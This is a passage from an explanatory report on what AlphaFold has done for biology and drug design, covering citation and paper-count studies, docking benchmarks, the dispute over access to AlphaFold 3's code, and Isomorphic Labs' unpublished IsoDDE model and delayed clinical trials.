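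### Research on proteins that had no structure

AlQuraishi expected larger effects outside structural biology. He thought AlphaFold might do for structure what DNA sequencing had done for genomics, and let biologists frame almost any question in terms of structures. He expected this to take years, maybe decades, because people tend to use a new medium like the old one at first, as early television networks did by filling the screen with talking heads.

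Hill and Stein looked for early signs of AlphaFold's effect in the papers that Swiss-Prot's curators link to each protein, leaving out papers that report structures. Only about 8 per cent of Swiss-Prot proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little information about those proteins but a lot about most of the others. If AlphaFold helped, the number of papers on proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster after 2021.

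The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers. In its simplest form, their model is

expected papers = exp(a + b × unsolved + c × after + d × unsolved × after)

Here "unsolved" is 1 for a protein without an experimental structure and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 for the years after AlphaFold's release. The coefficient d measures the extra growth for unsolved proteins. One estimate of d was 0.201, which is an increase of about 22 per cent (e^0.201 − 1). Counting papers that cover several proteins in other ways gave increases of 16 to 25 per cent. Papers on solved and unsolved proteins had grown at similar rates before 2021, but the gap had grown to 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. When Hill and Stein also treated a protein as solved if it had a fairly similar solved relative, the increase fell to between 7 and 17 per cent.

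These figures compare unsolved proteins with solved ones, so they show a shift in research more clearly than a speed-up. If research on solved proteins stayed level, an estimate of 22 per cent would mean 22 per cent more papers on unsolved ones. But if biologists cut their work on solved proteins by 10 per cent to switch to unsolved ones, the same estimate would mean only about 10 per cent more papers on unsolved proteins.

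AlphaFold is also cited surprisingly rarely. By 2024, about 2 per cent of all these papers cited its main papers. The rate was about 50 per cent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold was behind the shift, but that is still 3 per cent or less. If AlphaFold increased papers on unsolved proteins by 35 per cent, it accounts for about a quarter of them (0.35 / 1.35 = 26 per cent), so roughly nine in ten of those extra papers must not have cited it. Hill and Stein think that many users do not cite AlphaFold, which is plausible for someone who only glances at a prediction on a website, but that is still a lot of missing citations.

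Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in a different set of papers, which makes the result more convincing. They used a language model to identify papers that use structural information. Among these, the share about genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was falling before 2021, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above that earlier trend. Papers that did not use structural information showed no such change, so a general shift in biology after the pandemic is a less likely explanation.

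Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards proteins with previously unsolved structures. They used ChEMBL, a public database of tests of how small molecules act on proteins. Their estimate is imprecise. Only 1 per cent of Swiss-Prot proteins appear in these data, and companies keep many of their tests private.

Hill and Stein suspect that biologists first have to learn what the proteins with newly predicted structures do. Structural biologists had a reason to solve the structure of HIV-1 protease because researchers had already shown that the virus was not infectious without a working form of the enzyme. Most unsolved proteins lack that kind of evidence, though more may be coming, since papers connecting these proteins to disease increased sharply in 2024.

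### AlQuraishi's forecast five years on

AlQuraishi's three-to-five-year period ended in December 2025. By then crystallographers were still adding about 10,000 structures a year to the PDB, according to the review *Cryo-EM* (2026). That number had been level since 2015, apart from a small rise during the pandemic, so the plateau began well before AlphaFold 2. Cryo-EM had reached about 7,200 structures a year and was still growing.

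Those figures seem to count structures when they become public, which can be up to a year after deposit. RCSB PDB, the archive's US partner, reports in *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* that new deposits reached a record 20,975 in 2025, with 53.1 per cent from crystallography and 45.3 per cent from cryo-EM. It later reported that cryo-EM was ahead in the first quarter of 2026, with 54.5 per cent of deposits against 44.5 per cent for crystallography. Crystallography's share was about 2,360 structures, down from a quarterly average of about 2,780 in 2025, but one quarter is too short to establish a decline.

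AlQuraishi was right that AlphaFold would help crystallographers at first and that cryo-EM would do well, although cryo-EM was already growing fast in 2020. The fall in demand he predicted for crystallography had not appeared in the number of deposited structures by the end of 2025. Deposits are an imperfect measure of demand, because crystallographers can deposit many structures of one protein with different molecules bound to it. But he seems to have underestimated how many new questions a good prediction would raise, since Mohnen and Gans found that experimenters did more work on well-predicted proteins.

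He has shortened his timetable for biology as a whole. He hopes to see a virtual cell, a computer model of an entire living cell that would show how it responds to a mutation or a drug. For years he guessed that this would arrive in 2050, but by February 2025 he had moved the date to 2040, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Working Toward a Virtual Cell* (2025). He wants to go from predicting molecules to predicting how they assemble, and then how they move and work, so the date depends heavily on better predictions of alternative conformations.

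## What AlphaFold has done for drug design, and the dispute over access to AlphaFold 3

Andrei Lupas, a CASP14 assessor, said of AlphaFold in Nature's *‘It will change everything’* in 2020, "This will change medicine." Demis Hassabis had similar hopes, and in 2021 he founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet, Google's parent company, to design drugs with AI.

Mohammed AlQuraishi was more cautious, writing in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold would most likely not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost of a new drug comes after chemists have designed the molecule. Even fast, routine crystallography would not change that. He also noted that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein on its own, whereas drug chemists usually need to see it with a molecule bound to it, often to an accuracy finer than 1 Å. He thought AlphaFold might be more useful for designing drugs that are themselves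 proteins, such as antibodies, where the finest details matter less.

John Jumper also played down AlphaFold's immediate effect on medicine, telling MIT Technology Review in November 2025 that protein structure had never been the only obstacle to curing diseases.

### Why a good structure can fail at docking

Docking programs work out how a ligand, such as a drug, fits into a protein's binding site by trying it in many positions and orientations, called poses, and scoring each one. The binding site is usually a pocket lined with side chains, and one side chain pointing the wrong way can fill the space where the ligand should go. Many pockets also change shape when a ligand binds, but AlphaFold 2 generally predicts the unbound shape, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*.

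The usual measure of error can hide these problems. Root mean squared deviation (RMSD) combines the distance d of each of n atoms from its true position:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Suppose 95 of the 100 atoms in a pocket are 0.5 Å out of place, and the other five, in a side chain that points the wrong way, are 4 Å out. The RMSD is √((95 × 0.25 + 5 × 16) / 100), or about 1 Å. The ligand may not fit, even though an RMSD of 1 Å looks excellent.

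Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023), in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, tested AlphaFold 2 on G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), the targets of 35 per cent of drugs approved in the US. They chose receptors that had no experimental structure in April 2018, when AlphaFold 2's training data ends. They compared AlphaFold's models with older ones that other researchers had built from the structures of related proteins. AlphaFold's binding pockets were much more accurate, with a median RMSD of 1.3 Å against 3.3 Å for the older models. AlphaFold's error was nearly as small as the difference between two experimental structures of the same receptor with different ligands bound.

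They then docked between 40 and 54 known ligands to each set of structures and counted a pose as correct if it was within 2 Å of the real one. The success rate was 15 per cent with AlphaFold's models and 9 per cent with the older ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With experimental structures it was 44 per cent, even though those structures had a different ligand bound. Two other docking methods gave the same pattern.

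AlphaFold's models did worse even when their pockets had the same RMSD as the experimental ones. For the anti-nausea drug aprepitant, AlphaFold's pocket was closer to the true shape than the pocket in an experimental structure with another ligand bound, yet docking to AlphaFold's pocket placed the drug much less accurately. AlphaFold's errors were small but probably in places that mattered for binding. The problem extends beyond GPCRs, as the review of computing methods gives success rates of about 20 per cent for AlphaFold 2 models and 40 per cent for crystal structures on a broader collection of proteins.

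Sometimes the docking program is the weaker part. Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, tried to work out which proteins antibacterial compounds act on. They tested 39,128 compounds on *E. coli*, found 218 that strongly inhibited its growth, and docked these to AlphaFold 2's predicted structures of 296 proteins that the bacterium needs to live. The program predicted strong binding to at least three of the proteins for 86 per cent of the active compounds and for 86 per cent of a sample of inactive ones.

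The team then measured how all 218 compounds affected 12 of the proteins in the laboratory. They scored the predictions by auROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen real interaction above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the program averaged 0.48. It did no better with experimental structures, so more accurate AlphaFold structures would not have helped much. Rescoring the poses with machine learning raised the average to as much as 0.63. *DynamicBind*, a later model that adjusts the protein's shape around the ligand, reached 0.68 on the same data.

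### Searches for new drug molecules

AlphaFold 2 did better in real searches, where researchers dock a large library of molecules to a protein and test the best-scoring ones in the laboratory. Lyu and colleagues reported the most direct comparison of AlphaFold 2 models with experimental structures in *Science* in 2024. They used both to search for molecules that bind to either of two receptors, sigma-2 and the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A. With either kind of structure, about half of the molecules tested on sigma-2 bound to it, and about a quarter of those tested on 5-HT2A did.

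This is consistent with the poor results with known ligands. To reproduce a known pose, the predicted pocket has to match the shape the protein takes around that particular ligand, while a search only has to find some molecules that bind. When Lyu and colleagues determined the structure of 5-HT2A with one of their new molecules bound, parts of the pocket resembled AlphaFold's prediction. The pocket may therefore really take the predicted shape, but around different ligands.

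Another search looked for molecules that activate TAAR1, a receptor of interest for psychiatric drugs. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* compared an AlphaFold model with an older kind of model. According to the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, 18 of 30 tested compounds were active with the AlphaFold model, and 7 of 32 were active with the older model.

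*Combining AlphaFold with Focused Virtual Library Design* describes a less successful search. Chemists tested 18 compounds against two closely related receptors, CCR5 and CCR2. One compound clearly inhibited CCR5, and three bound moderately to CCR2. These hit rates are still respectable, since those in large laboratory screens are often far below 5 per cent. But the chemists warned that researchers may need to adjust some of the amino acids in AlphaFold's models before using them.

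AlphaFold also helped researchers search for drugs that target CDK20, a protein with little structural information. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* describes a team that combined AlphaFold's predicted structure with other AI tools. Within 30 days, they chose the target, designed and made seven compounds, and found one that bound weakly. In another 30 days, they made six more and found one that bound about 16 times as strongly and slowed the growth of liver cancer cells. This was impressively fast, but finding a compound that binds is only the start of a drug programme, and the team does not say how long the same search would have taken without AlphaFold.

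AlphaFold's advantage is also smaller for drug targets than for proteins in general, because researchers already knew more about drug targets. By 2017, 80 per cent of human drug targets shared at least half their sequence with a protein of known structure, according to a figure that Karelina and colleagues cite. Chemists could often use the related protein's structure to build a usable model of the target. This may be one reason Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures.

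### How AlphaFold 3 places a ligand

AlphaFold 3 predicts the protein and the ligand together, which addresses one of AlphaFold 2's main weaknesses. It takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and uses a method called diffusion to produce coordinates for all their atoms. During training, DeepMind's researchers added random noise to the atom positions in known structures, and the network learned to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in many small steps, using what it has computed about the sequence and the pairs of amino acids. The pocket and the ligand take shape at the same time, so the pocket can form around the ligand.

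Different random starts can give different structures, so users often run the network several times and choose the prediction with the highest confidence score. Diffusion also tends to produce realistic-looking structure in regions of a protein that have none. To reduce this, DeepMind also trained the network on AlphaFold 2 predictions, which show such regions as long, loose loops.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein-ligand complexes. The model placed about 76 per cent of the ligands within 2 Å of their true positions. Vina, a standard docking program, placed about 52 per cent that accurately, even though it was given the experimental structure of each protein.

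Docking is still faster. *Ultra-large virtual screening unveils potent agonists of the neuromodulatory orphan receptor GPR139* found AlphaFold 3 about 100 times slower than a docking program, too slow to search a very large library. For one new molecule, AlphaFold 3's pose was 2.7 Å from the experimental one and the docked pose was 2.9 Å away, so neither would have passed the 2 Å test. AlphaFold 3 captured more of the contacts between the molecule and the receptor, but its training data included structures of this receptor.

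Drug companies often want predictions for molecules and binding sites unlike any in the training data. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of about 2,600 protein-ligand complexes newer than the training data of AlphaFold 3 and similar models. They sorted the complexes by how closely the ligand and its pocket resembled something in that data. All the models they tested did well on complexes that closely resembled the training data and much worse on those that didn't, which suggests that the predictions relied partly on memorization.

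AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly only about a quarter of the time on the least familiar complexes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, concedes that the model "can struggle to generalise". Its high average on PoseBusters therefore overstates how useful it would be for a new kind of drug or target.

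### The dispute over AlphaFold 3's code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Hassabis, who headed both DeepMind and Isomorphic, called the model's predictions of interactions "incredibly important for drug discovery", Fortune (2024) reported. The paper came with a written outline of the algorithms but, unlike the AlphaFold 2 paper, no code. DeepMind opened a free website for non-commercial use, but the site limited daily predictions and accepted only a short list of common ligands, so researchers could not use it to test a new drug molecule.

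More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting its publication of the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. They argued that other researchers could not properly check or build on the results, and that *Nature* had failed to follow its own policy on sharing code. The paper's reviewers had not had the code either. *Nature* replied in an editorial that its policy allows exceptions. It mentioned biosecurity risks and argued that journals should encourage companies to publish research they might otherwise keep secret.

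DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3 partly for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. According to Scientific American, giving AlphaFold away had reportedly already caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

Days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights, the trained values that the network needs to make predictions. The terms also barred users from training similar models on AlphaFold 3's output.

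By then other groups had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the published description. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before DeepMind released its code. Researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, built Protenix. OpenFold3, which AlQuraishi's group helped to develop, came out in preview in October 2025. In 2025 the MIT group released Boltz-2, which, unlike AlphaFold 3, predicts binding affinity, or how strongly a molecule binds. By February 2026, such models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3's performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

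The restrictions kept academic researchers from running AlphaFold 3 on molecules of their own choosing, or modifying it, for about six months. Several groups also spent time and computing power repeating work that DeepMind had already done. Companies had to wait longer for an independent version they could use, because the November release still excluded them. But AlphaFold 2 and its database remained free for everyone, and the published method for AlphaFold 3 was detailed enough for others to copy within months. The critics were right that outsiders could not check the paper at first, but the delay to research was fairly short.

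### Isomorphic's unpublished model

Isomorphic disclosed much less about its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). The company released a 27-page report on IsoDDE's results in February 2026 and has no plans to explain how the system works. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that IsoDDE was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but that "we know nothing of the details".

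He was especially impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules. On the hardest complexes in Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE placed the ligand correctly about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs also reports that IsoDDE predicts binding affinity more accurately than physics-based methods, which are slow and need an experimental structure. In a test on 334 antibody complexes, IsoDDE produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. If these results hold up, IsoDDE has made real progress on the problems that limited earlier versions, though it would still get the pose wrong about half the time on unfamiliar targets.

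Outsiders cannot easily check Isomorphic's claims about its model's performance. The computational chemist Pat Walters told the trade press that information about the test molecules can easily leak into the training data of a model that predicts activity. Isomorphic did not describe how it had prevented this, so he found the model's performance hard to judge, according to an article on Patsnap Synapse. Other companies have also become more secretive. Chai Discovery, for example, has not made its later model, Chai-2, public.

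Researchers also disagree about whether others can catch up with IsoDDE. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, and that nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much such data helped. If the data was essential, academic groups could not match IsoDDE with better algorithms alone. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that it was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

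In 2020, AlQuraishi thought that DeepMind would make a serious push into small molecules because of their commercial value, but that much of the useful data lay inside companies. He predicted that some of the resulting work would be "entirely locked up from view".

### Progress towards clinical trials

Isomorphic has taken longer than planned to reach human trials. In 2024 Hassabis said that its first drugs would enter trials by the end of 2025. Clinical Trials Arena reported in July 2025 that the company was "staffing up" to dose its first patients. By early 2026 the company had moved its target to the end of that year, according to Agent Scout (2026). In April 2026 Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said it was "gearing up to go into the clinic".

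Investors are still funding Isomorphic Labs (2026), which announced a $5 billion round on 17 November, bringing its total raised to $7.7 billion. The company reported positive results from preclinical work (laboratory and animal studies done before human trials) on its own cancer and immunology drugs and on drugs for its partners. But it did not publish the data, name the first drug it would test or give a date for the first dose. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, described the company as still trying to move from developing models to bringing medicines to the clinic.

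Eli Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic Labs $82.5 million upfront in deals worth up to about $4 billion, according to Dubach (2026). The upfront payments are about 2 per cent of the total, and most of the rest depends on the drugs meeting later goals.

Other companies' AI-discovered drugs have gone further, though they were found using many methods and it is often hard to tell whether AlphaFold contributed. Dubach puts the success rate of AI-discovered drugs in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, at 80 to 90 per cent, against a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase II, the first test of whether a drug works in patients, the rate was about 40 per cent for both AI-discovered and conventional drugs. The US regulator had not approved any AI-discovered drug by February 2026.

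These figures fit AlQuraishi's forecast. A better structure can help chemists make a molecule that binds to its target, but many drugs fail in Phase II because blocking the target does not help the patient. Isomorphic's first trials would test its molecules directly, but early safety trials would provide little evidence of whether the molecules treat disease.
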